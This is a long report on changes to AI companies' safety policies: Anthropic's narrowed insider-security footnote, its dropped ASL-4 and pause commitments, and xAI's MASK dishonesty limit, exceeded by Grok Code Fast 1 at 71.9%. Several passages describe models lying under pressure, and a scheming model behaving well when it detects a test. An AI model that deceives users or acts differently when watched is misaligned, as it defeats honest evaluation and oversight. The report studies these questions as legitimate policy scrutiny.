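He had some sympathy for the argument about weapons, though he pointed out that people might steal a valuable model for other reasons and that it could then spread widely. He was much less persuaded by the argument about AI research. A model that can replace an entry-level researcher is fast, cheap and probably superhuman at some narrow tasks, so it could speed up AI development considerably for whoever holds it. If a careless or hostile developer stole it, the danger would increase even if the model never sabotaged anyone.

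The problem is worse because level-3 security must be good enough for every model from the level-3 thresholds up to the point where level 4 begins. Greenblatt estimated that Anthropic might not need level 4 until its models made AI research roughly five times as fast. He thought AI R&D-4 should trigger level-4 security, which is close to what Anthropic had expected before March.

Greenblatt also worried about attackers who remain on Anthropic's list. Organised criminals commonly break in by hijacking an employee's account, so he doubted that a company could be "highly protected" against them if it was not protected against the employee. Two of Anthropic's measures partly address this. Under its two-party control system, an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires. The company had also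 begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which makes it hard to remove a very large file unnoticed. Both measures should hinder dishonest employees as well as hijacked accounts, so Anthropic's actual security against insiders may have been better than the new footnote required.

He also argued that one of the easiest ways for employees to judge a company's security is to ask, "Could I steal this?" Under the old footnote, an engineer who thought the answer was yes had grounds for a complaint, but an engineer with access no longer does, because Anthropic's new footnote drops the promise to stop them.

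Greenblatt anticipated the reply that other companies would release equally dangerous models with weaker security anyway. He thought OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to have crossed the weapons threshold, with much worse protections. But Anthropic had written its policy to describe what would keep risks acceptable if every developer did the same. The policy also allows Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic must then acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. In May, Anthropic changed the definition of an insider instead of using this clause, and that change carried no such obligations.

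### How many people does the footnote exclude?

Greenblatt could not tell how many employees the exclusion covered, because Anthropic had not explained what "systems that process model weights" were. He guessed that it might cover a large share of the technical staff if the phrase included everyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface. Anthropic referred to a "relatively small number" of employees capable of theft, which suggests that the company had a lower figure in mind, but it didn't publish one.

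The question came up again that November in Habryka (2025), *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, which started from the policy's promise to resist corporate espionage teams. Anthropic's models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that if a senior executive at one of those companies ordered the theft of Claude's weights, a competent team with physical access to the machines could probably steal them. If so, Anthropic would be in breach of its own policy.

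Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, first replied that the company applied level 3 in all its cloud environments. He later said that the May change addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, wrote that the May change put this threat outside the policy. Habryka concluded that Anthropic was counting cloud companies' employees as "insiders" and their executives as sophisticated insiders. Other people he asked had taken "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that readers would expect the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, but that Anthropic's reading covered 2,000 to 3,000.

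Karnofsky disputed this. He did not believe that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and he expected more of the excluded people to be inside Anthropic than outside it. He also doubted that any of these companies had a team for stealing from its partners. Habryka himself estimated only about a 6% chance that one of them would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year. But he pointed out that the footnote refers to access to *systems* that process weights, which is broader than authorised access to the weights, since a data-centre manager can have physical access to a machine without permission to read what is on it.

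Habryka is right about the wording, and Anthropic's description of the May change as "a minor revision" is hard to accept, because in this exchange six months later two of its employees were relying on that revision to exclude the companies that host its models. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer language in the next version, but also that he had come to doubt that so much specific detail belonged in the policy. The next version, 3.0, was a complete rewrite in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet.

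### Was Anthropic already breaking its policy?

Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had been out of compliance before 14 May. Level-3 security was required as soon as Anthropic found that it couldn't rule out the need for it, and the company must have been testing Opus 4 for some time before the release. Anthropic had little reason to lower the security standard a week before launch if it already met the old one, so for a period it may have had a model that required level 3 without meeting the standard then in force.

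Greenblatt offered several innocent explanations. Anthropic could have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, or by deleting every copy of the weights outside secure storage until the new text took effect. A late security review might also have revealed a weakness, which the company covered with temporary measures while it changed the policy. Anthropic could also technically have reached its verdict on Opus 4 only after 14 May, but Greenblatt hoped it had not, because that would have left about a week before the release. It would have been especially bad, in his view, if the company had delayed its tests until the standard was lower.

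Anthropic's own account suggests that it may also never have made the formal finding that would have started the clock before it released Opus 4. After releasing its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to apply level 3 to the next one whether or not tests required it. When it announced the new protections, it wrote that it still had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them. This explanation is only partly convincing, because Anthropic also wrote in its report that it "could not rule out the need" for level 3, and under the policy that is enough to make level 3 compulsory.

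There is no direct evidence that Anthropic broke the policy. The suspicion rests on the timing, and outsiders can't test it without knowing when the company reached its conclusion about Opus 4 and what security it had in place that day. The policy provides for an outside review of procedural compliance about once a year, which could examine these dates.

Another level-3 requirement suggests that Anthropic had little margin. The policy anticipates that 5 to 10% of employees will work on security, and the company reported 5.2%, compared with about 8% of a smaller staff a year earlier.

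Greenblatt did not think the immediate danger was great. He guessed that current models with no protections at all would cause about 50,000 deaths a year in expectation, and he wrote that a temporary lapse in security for Opus 4 didn't seem like a big deal. He was more concerned that the public would again have to trust Anthropic's own account when a model was far more dangerous.

### The promise to define level 4

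On the day of the release, the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely reported a different discrepancy in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. In version 1.0 Anthropic had committed "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", where ASL stands for AI Safety Level. The purpose was to set the rules before building the models they apply to. A company that writes the limits afterwards will be tempted to write ones that its model passes. Anthropic was now treating Opus 4 as a level-3 model, but Lovely could find no definition of level 4 in the current policy.

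An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels work. After he published, Anthropic contacted him again to say that the current policy does define capability thresholds for level 4. Lovely added this to the article but noted that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model getting close to those thresholds.

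Both sides were partly right, because "defining level 4" can mean several things:

| Part of level 4 | Position when Anthropic released Opus 4 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Defined in March 2025 (CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5) |
| Warning-sign tests | Not set out in the policy, though Anthropic tested Opus 4 against higher thresholds |
| Security standard | One line, on protection against theft by states |
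| Deployment standard | Left to a future update |

The same confusion appeared on the forums. One critic wrote that Anthropic had released a level-3 model without defining level 4. An Anthropic employee replied that this was false, naming CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 as the thresholds, and the critic apologised and retracted the claim. But the employee's correction was partly wrong, because AI R&D-4 requires only level-3 security.

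The spokesperson's answer about October 2024 was also inaccurate, or at least incomplete. Version 2.0 changed what the levels meant, but in it Anthropic still promised to add the thresholds for level 4 and to check any level-3 model against them before deploying it. The company kept that promise. It dropped its older commitment on tests in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, less than eight weeks before it released Opus 4. In the change log, it wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment. By pointing to October, the spokesperson made the change look more than five months older than it was.

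Anthropic said it dropped the promise because capability thresholds don't come in neat levels, so it made more sense to reconsider the whole list each time it upgraded its safeguards. This is a fair point about a system in which the AI R&D-4 threshold requires level 3 safeguards, but it doesn't explain why the company couldn't also define the tests early. Lovely himself later called the change small compared with what other leading companies had done. He was more concerned that a commitment is not worth much if the company can change it when it comes due. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, because the board has to approve each revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable.

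### Is "quietly" fair?

Lovely and Greenblatt both used the word, but it does not fit both changes equally well. Anthropic described the May change in the policy's change log, with a paragraph of justification, and mentioned it on its page of past versions. It also published a redline, a copy of the policy with every alteration marked, which OpenAI and Google did not do for the revisions that dropped persuasion and autonomy. Greenblatt thanked Anthropic for all this in the same post, though one reader of the post still had to ask where the redline was.

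Anthropic does not seem to have drawn further attention to the change. In its report on level 3, it listed sophisticated insiders as out of scope and referred readers to version 2.2, but did not mention that the exclusion was eight days old. In the main text of its announcement, it promised to keep improving "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats", which a reader could easily take to mean that the standard already covered them. "Quietly" is accurate if it means that Anthropic did not publicise the change, but not if it implies that the company hid it.

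The word fits the March change better. Anthropic openly recorded in the change log at the back of the PDF that it was dropping the promise on tests. But on its page of past versions, Anthropic (2026) describes the update as "minor" and mentions only the new commitment to reconsider the thresholds, not the old one it replaced, so someone who relied on that page would think Anthropic had only added a promise. The page also has no redline for the March change, though it has one for May.

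Neither finding came from The Midas Project. Lovely published his in his own newsletter, and Greenblatt's began as a thread on X and spread to LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. On X, Lovely called Greenblatt's finding a more significant retreat than the one he had reported himself. Mainstream and trade publications were covering the new protections that week. Time had interviewed Anthropic's chief scientist about the risk that Opus 4 could help novices make biological weapons. In TechRepublic, Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that Anthropic had tightened its security, and the line under the headline described measures "to prevent anyone from stealing the entire model weights". Since 14 May, those measures had no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that process the weights.

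## xAI moves from a draft to a final policy (2025)

In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of Grok, published a draft safety framework and promised an updated version within three months, but the update took more than six. In it, xAI said it would deploy a model only if the model lied on fewer than half the questions in a test called MASK. Six days later the company reported that a new coding model had lied on 71.9% of them. AI Lab Watch noticed the discrepancy, and the press reported it. By June 2026 xAI had removed the numerical limit from its framework.

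### A draft with blanks in it

The frameworks promised in Seoul were due at the French summit in February 2025. On February 10, xAI (2025) published an eight-page framework marked "draft". The draft covered two broad risk domains: malicious use, which included CBRN weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and loss of control. xAI wrote most thresholds in the form "X% (e.g. 15%)" and said it would choose the real benchmarks and numbers for malicious use in a future version.

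The draft applied only to "future models not currently in development". In a later training-data disclosure, xAI (2025) wrote that it had begun training Grok 4 and the coding model Grok Code Fast 1 in about September 2024. If training counts as development, the draft would have covered neither model.

In a press release of 19 February, carried in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), The Midas Project named xAI among the companies that had not fully kept their Seoul promises. The next day xAI (2025) reissued the draft, still calling it the "first draft iteration", and added an exception without marking it as new. Grok could now answer dangerous requests if the information was already easy to find, for example through an internet search. The exception makes some sense because refusing to repeat such information achieves little,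 but xAI itself warned in the final version that models could help people build weapons by compiling knowledge quickly, and much of that knowledge may be public.

The three months ended on 10 May without a new version. The Midas Project reported the missed deadline, and TechCrunch covered it. Because xAI had given a date, anyone could check this without comparing two texts. Fortune (2025) reported that in July xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, without a safety report.

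### What the final version settled

On 20 August, xAI (2025) published its final policy, the Risk Management Framework, which was no longer restricted to future models. The company has since replaced that text at least twice.

| Risk domain | Draft, February 2025 | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Example limits on four tests | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | Same | No number |
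| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Named, no limit | Named, risk judged acceptable | Same | No number |
| Cyberattack | Example limits on two tests | No number | No number | No number |
| Loss of control | Example limits on MASK and on four measures of a model's values | Lies on fewer than 1 in 2 MASK questions | Same | No number |
| Manipulation | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named, no number |

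The August version has the same two broad domains as the draft and only two firm numbers. The limit on restricted queries comes from an internal set of biology and chemistry questions that xAI wrote with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. xAI took the MASK limit from the draft's example. It dropped the measures of a model's values, which would have tested for a preference for power or for spreading similar models, and for resistance to having its values changed.

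xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) includes Grok 4's results on the draft's other tests, so it is possible to see how that model would have done against the example limits.

| Test | Example limit in the draft | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| VCT (problems in virology laboratories) | 15% | 60%, text questions only |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology knowledge) | 65% | 87% |
| ProtocolQA (repairing laboratory protocols) | 50% | 76% |
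| BioLP-bench (finding mistakes in protocols) | 20% | 47% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 43% |
| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous hacking knowledge) | 50% | 79% |
| MASK (lying under pressure) | Under 50% | 43% |

Grok 4 exceeded all six of the draft's limits on dangerous abilities and met the limit on lying, the only one xAI kept. The comparison isn't quite fair, though. The draft called safeguards "adequate only if" scores were within the thresholds, which suggests that the thresholds applied to scores with safeguards on, but xAI measured these abilities with its safeguards removed. Some of the example limits were also odd from the start. The best models were already scoring 35.4% on VCT in January 2025, more than twice the limit in the draft.

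In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch considered the loss of these thresholds the biggest difference from the draft. He accepted that xAI didn't need them for biology and chemistry, where the company now conceded that Grok 4 had strong abilities and relied on safeguards instead. The lack of a threshold is harder to excuse for cyberattacks. xAI wrote that outside testers had found its models less able than a human professional, but it set no level at which it would do more than train the models to refuse.

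xAI also weakened several verbs. In the draft, if it learned of an imminent and seriously harmful event, it "would immediately notify" the police and other agencies. In the final version it "may notify" them, if it decides this is warranted. It "would" shut down a system that made a catastrophe unjustifiably more likely, and now it "may". A promise to have internal and external teams attack Grok's safeguards is gone, and so is the sentence containing "adequate only if".

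Other parts improved. xAI now listed the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon where it restricts Grok's help, such as getting round controls on supplies, and described filters that block those topics. In the draft, xAI had said it intended to protect its models against "a motivated non-state actor"; now it claimed that it already did. Stein-Perlman did not believe this. On the same day, news broke that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations, and a week later Musk said that an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository.

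### A paragraph disappears from the Grok 4 report

xAI published its first model card, its name for a system card, on the same day as the framework. A day or two later it removed a paragraph on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, which Stein-Perlman preserved. According to the paragraph, the institute had found that Grok 4 without safeguards posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, as other leading models did. xAI did not announce the edit, and the card was still dated 20 August.

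This is an unlisted change. Stein-Perlman found it somewhat suspicious that xAI deleted the tester's name but kept its claim about third-party testing of Grok's hacking abilities, though he said he didn't know what had happened. The institute may have asked xAI to remove the passage. The deletion hid less than it might seem to, because xAI had already conceded the main point about biology elsewhere.

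### What MASK measures

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) has 1,000 questions. For each one, the tester gives the model a reason to lie and records its answer, asks about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes, and compares the two. In an example that Stein-Perlman quotes, the model plays a marketing assistant for the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes to the tourist but no when asked neutrally, it has lied.

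The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Evasive answers, refusals and questions on which the model has no settled belief therefore lower the rate. Grok 2 lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on 14%, and the other 23% fell in between. A model that lied on 49% of the questions and evaded the rest would pass xAI's test without giving an honest answer.

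Stein-Perlman thought 50% was far too high, but his main objection was that the test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The zoo assistant lies under pressure from instructions to promote the zoo. A scheming model would instead behave well whenever it picked up signs of a test, so a good MASK score can't distinguish it from a harmless model. A model can also be honest and still have harmful goals. If xAI trained its models specifically to do well on MASK, the score would become even less informative.

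A reader of Stein-Perlman's post added that any recent model would realise it isn't a zoo employee and would guess that it was being tested. Stein-Perlman agreed that the model would probably be suspicious but thought the other problems were much larger. xAI acknowledged in its framework that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises a testing environment.

xAI's own explanations for its scores support Stein-Perlman's reading. It attributed the coding model's high rate partly to safety training that teaches the model to answer any request without clear criminal intent. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), it suggested that a later model lied less because it had become better at following instructions. Both explanations concern how a model handles what people ask of it, and neither is about goals the model might have of its own.

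Stein-Perlman thinks no existing benchmark could give much evidence against catastrophic misalignment, so he did not propose a better one. He preferred Google's plan, which includes safeguards meant to work even if the model is hostile, and Anthropic's reliance on audits for signs of misalignment.

### Grok Code Fast 1 exceeds the limit

In its August framework, xAI set its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment" as a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. In its announcement, xAI wrote that it had "quietly released" the model a week earlier under the codename "sonic", so programmers may have been using it at about the time xAI published the limit.

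xAI wrote that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns", because the model was meant for coding and the company didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. It also argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in every dangerous area it had tested, and so presented a low risk. Gallagher describes xAI's position as being that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. That is a fair account of where the argument leads, but xAI never said so. The model card does not mention the threshold at all.

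The argument is weak. xAI acknowledged in the same document that people could use the model for general chat through its API, which is how the company had run the MASK test. Coding is also a strange activity to exempt from a rule about loss of control, because a coding agent edits files and runs commands and so has more ways to do damage than a chatbot. Gallagher and Stein-Perlman both made versions of this point. The comparison with Grok 4 is better, since a less capable model is probably easier to contain. But as Stein-Perlman wrote in a coda to his review, the rule applied "full stop", whatever a model's abilities or purpose.

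Elsewhere in the framework, xAI wrote that for a particular type of release the expected benefits might "outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". This qualifies "full stop", and xAI could have argued that it covered a cheap, fast coding tool, but did not. If the clause does cover an ordinary product launch, the MASK limit applies only when xAI chooses to apply it.

The Information reported Stein-Perlman's finding about a month later, in the week that California's governor signed SB 53. It said that xAI had broken its own safety policy, credited AI Lab Watch with pointing this out, and suggested that xAI should heed the new law. Stein-Perlman told the publication that xAI was breaking the policy and "trying to do so quietly". xAI had published the 71.9% result in a table, but left out the threshold that readers needed to interpret it.

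Stein-Perlman could identify xAI's breach by comparing two public documents, which showed a result of 71.9 against a threshold of 50. Google had room to argue over Deep Think because its rule on upgraded models depended on a "material" increase in performance, but xAI's numerical threshold left no such room. Outsiders can detect a breach of a precise threshold without the company's help, even when meeting it would be little evidence of safety, as Stein-Perlman believed was the case here. xAI therefore got a headline for exceeding a number that a company with a vaguer policy would not have published.

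A numerical limit also needs a stated method of measurement. xAI did not specify whether its other limit, 5% for restricted biology and chemistry queries, applies when users try to get around the safeguards. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported that its filter missed 3% of restricted biology queries, and 20% when the query included an attack on the filter. The model might still have refused some of the queries the filter missed, so outsiders can't tell from these figures whether xAI breached its limit.

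### From 49% to no number

Grok 4 Fast also exceeded 50% in one of its two modes. According to *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in Microsoft's model catalogue, it lied on 63% of MASK questions when it answered without reasoning and on 47% when it reasoned first. The framework does not specify which mode counts.

In November xAI reported a lying rate of 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking and 46% for the version that answers directly. (Gallagher mistakenly calls the 49% an "honesty rate".) Grok 4 had scored 43%, so the newer model was worse on the only measure of loss of control for which xAI had set a limit, though it stayed just within that limit. On a test of 1,000 questions, the margin of error around 49% is about three percentage points either way, which xAI's rule does not take into account. There is no direct evidence that xAI tuned the model to pass, though a score so close to the limit raises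 that suspicion.

xAI renamed the policy the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework on 30 December 2025 and wrote that it complied with SB 53, which took effect two days later. xAI kept both limits word for word, even after the dispute. This made them considerably more serious, because exceeding them could now break state law as well.

The next result, which xAI reported in April 2026, was much better at 27% for Grok 4.20, but xAI used "a modified version" of MASK and didn't explain the modification. The card gives Grok 4's score as 43%, the same as on the original test, so it is unclear whether xAI ran the older model on the new version. Some of the improvement could come from the change in the test.

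xAI (2026) removed both limits in the version that took effect on 30 June 2026. The new version names four risk domains, taken from the European Union's code of practice: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Manipulation was new to the framework, though xAI had been testing for it since at least Grok 4.1 with the codeword game that OpenAI had used on GPT-4.5. The framework is stricter in some respects, as xAI now says it will proceed with a model "only" if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, and promises a full assessment at least once a year. But it refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" without giving a value for any of them, and it doesn't mention MASK. If removing both limits counts as a material modification under SB 53, xAI had to justify it publicly.

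xAI still runs a version of the test. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, has a section on "MASK-Rectified" and a change log, which records that the company corrected the MASK result five days after the card first appeared. That is better record-keeping than in 2025, when xAI deleted the British institute's findings without a note. But a model that lied on 71.9% of the questions would no longer exceed any limit in xAI's framework.

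## Anthropic gives up its promise to pause (February 2026)

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the earlier versions' central promise to hold back a dangerous model until it had good enough safeguards. Senior staff explained the change publicly, including to TIME, so nobody had to compare the two versions to discover it. Several smaller removals were much easier to miss. Anthropic has since revised the policy at least four times, and in November it declared that it had met the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

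### What replaced the promise

In version 2.2, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment always had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. As Williams and Freund of the research institute GovAI point out, Anthropic broadened the exception in version 2.0 to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

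Version 3.0 has two lists of safeguards for each capability threshold. One is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and the other is what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry safeguards "unilaterally." The two lists can differ greatly. For models that could help create weapons much worse than any past pandemic, Anthropic recommends that developers secure their weights to roughly level 4 on RAND's scale, a level meant to stop theft by states. Its own plan is to apply its existing level-3 protections to more uses of the model and to send policymakers recommendations on detecting such threats.

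Anthropic also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists dated public safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. The reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from all the company's public models and some that it uses only internally. Each report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because other developers' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

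Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. It will wait if it has, or is about to have, a model that meets the threshold for automated AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also wait until its own precautions are at least as good as its competitors' if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither situation seems likely in an industry where several companies have similar capabilities and disclose little about their precautions.

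### The thresholds before and after

The table combines Williams and Freund's comparison with the text of the two versions.

| Risk domain | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training; level-3 safeguards | Same, but only for weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages"; level-3 safeguards | Reworded |
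| More advanced chemical and biological weapons | Large boost to a state programme of moderate means; level-4 safeguards | Significant help towards weapons far worse than COVID-19; level-3 safeguards on more uses | Reworded, with weaker safeguards |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Part of the CBRN thresholds | None | Dropped |
| AI research, entry level | Model replaces a junior remote researcher; level-3 security and a written safety case | None | Merged into the threshold below |
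| AI research, dramatic acceleration | Two years of progress in one; level-4 security | Same measure; roadmap goals and Risk Reports | Kept, with weaker safeguards |
| Cyberattack | No threshold, "ongoing assessment" | None | Dropped |
| Self-replication | Checkpoint that leads to more tests | None | Dropped |
| Sabotage by a model | Covered by the written case for AI research | Own threshold; described in Risk Reports | Added |

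The new condition on known weapons is easy to overlook because the rest of the sentence barely changed. The old wording, archived in ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, covered help with any CBRN weapon. A model that helped a chemistry student make a small amount of poison gas might have crossed the old threshold but could fall short of the new one. This probably matters little for now, because Anthropic promises to keep its level-3 protections for its current models.

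The loss of the entry-level research threshold is more interesting because a model was getting close to it. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said this was "increasingly difficult" to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. If a later model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write a safety case on misalignment. The company had already begun writing sabotage reports for its strongest models before any such finding, and the new sabotage threshold covers much of the same danger. But under version 3.0, Anthropic promises only to describe this risk in its Risk Reports. The "strong argument" that a model won't carry out catastrophic sabotage is on the industry list, though the company expects to be able to make it.

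Williams and Freund noticed that Anthropic gave no reason in the policy for removing nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and cyberattack. They suggest that the company may now think these are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale the policy addresses. That is plausible for cyberattack, but removing it is still odd, because Anthropic's roadmap has a goal of automating investigations into cyberattacks carried out with its models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his August review of the company's second Risk Report, Mowshowitz called it strange, "even now", to leave cyberattacks out of the main threats. He understood the argument that they were not catastrophic enough by themselves but thought the company needed to deal with them in practice.

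### Why Anthropic gave it up

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in remarks quoted by PC Gamer that the company didn't feel "that it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues this more fully. If a careful developer pauses and the others do not, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" and said it wanted to prepare for it.

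The old exception for rivals already covered that situation, so the argument about competition doesn't fully explain why Anthropic had to rewrite the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, also made an argument about honesty. According to Williams and Freund, he thought the old policy put Anthropic under pressure to interpret ambiguous test results as showing no dangerous capability, because declaring one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The public would then get a falsely reassuring picture from a policy meant to warn it. Suppose, for example, that a company called Larkfield has promised to stop selling its chatbot once the chatbot can replace a junior researcher. If the tests are ambiguous and the staff interpreting them know that a "yes" would cost the company months of revenue, they may lean towards "no" without lying.

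Anthropic's experience with testing makes this more believable. In its announcement, the company described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing these tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time it finished. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act, but its own uncertainty made the case weak.

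Anthropic gave two more reasons: the American government had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety rules, and no single company could provide some of the safeguards that stronger models would need. It cited RAND's judgement that level 5 on RAND's security scale, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible". Anthropic said it had rejected the option of defining its higher safety levels so loosely that it would meet them easily, because this would be contrary to the spirit of the policy.

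Karnofsky's argument is the best of these, but it leaves out the reasons a company has to avoid declaring its model dangerous even without a pause, since customers, investors and regulators will read the declaration. Version 3.0 also gives Anthropic a new incentive to find that its rivals are just as dangerous, because that finding may allow it to go ahead, though it does at least have to write the comparison down.

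### What the critics objected to

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. Their main worry was that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have caused a scandal, and an actual pause would have been a costly and therefore believable warning to governments. They doubted that a Risk Report with the same conclusion would get the same reaction. But they had never thought Anthropic very likely to pause, and they preferred an open change to a promise that the company would break or escape by invoking the exception.

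They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. Neither promise would cost much or depend on rivals. They argued that if only regulation can solve the problem of competition, the company should lobby harder for it. They feared that other developers, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would copy the weaker commitments and skip the new reports.

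Mowshowitz was harsher about the remaining commitments. In the second of two posts titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he concluded that Anthropic had almost no meaningful ones left about releasing models, because it promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one. But in the first post he credited the company for breaking its commitment officially, which he thought was more honest than breaking it silently later and "especially better than silently changing the RSP right before a release". In May 2025, Greenblatt had accused the company of something close to that.

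The rewrite also fits Gallagher's complaint in The Midas Project's publication that SB 53 permits a weaker framework as long as the developer publishes and explains it. Anthropic did both. The state's rules on modifications may not even apply to this policy, because Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate compliance framework.

Much of the anger was about the past. Some people had believed that Anthropic was bound to pause, and Williams and Freund wrote that the company had failed to correct them. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He also called the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause the biggest change in the new version. The word "implied" understates a policy that Anthropic had introduced as a public commitment not to train or deploy.

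### What the announcement left out

Anthropic was far more open about this change than about the insider footnote of May 2025 or the dropped promise on level-4 tests. It published a long post about its reasons, and it explained in the policy's introduction why it no longer promises to reach an acceptable level of risk regardless of what its rivals do. Two senior people defended the decision in public, and the press reported the change within a day.

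Even so, the official post never uses the word "pause". In it, Anthropic says it is adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments", but readers have to work out which of the old ones it dropped. In the change log, the company called the update a comprehensive rewrite and linked to the post. Neither the post nor the log mentions the removal of nuclear weapons, cyberattack or the self-replication checkpoint, the merging of the research thresholds, or the new condition on known weapons. Anthropic's page of versions also has no redline for 3.0, though it has one for each of the next three updates. A redline of a complete rewrite would mark most of the text as changed, but without one, outsiders have to match the old and new thresholds by hand.

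Watchdog groups therefore still had work to do, though less of it was likely to make headlines. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, but overstated the old policy. It wrote that the company would have stopped training unless it could be "certain" that its AI would be safe, when the standard was acceptable risk.

At least one site, Mentat, still wrote in *The pause Anthropic deleted* that the company had "quietly removed the one unconditional promise" in its policy. Mentat is a small curated site, so this is weak evidence about the press in general. Both parts of the description are wrong, because Anthropic had discussed the change with a major magazine and the promise had never been unconditional. "Quietly" would describe the removal of cyberattack much better.

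The Risk Reports also gave outsiders something new to check, because each one contains an argument that an expert can test. METR reviewed the first report using material that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic had argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or its weaker models automating research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. METR (2026) later published an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

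The second report, in August, was 186 pages long. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings, but neither rose above "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in the classifiers that block dangerous requests. These classifiers are part of the level-3 protections, the firmest promise left in the policy, and comparing texts could not have revealed the gap.

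### Four more versions by July

Anthropic published versions 3.1 to 3.4 between April and July 2026 and described each in the change log. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 changed how the company decides whether it has automated AI research.

In February, the threshold was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. The second is much easier to reach, because twice as much research does not usually produce twice as much progress. In April, Anthropic confirmed it meant the pace of progress. In the same update, it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy doesn't cover. Anthropic said it had always been free to do so, as any company is.

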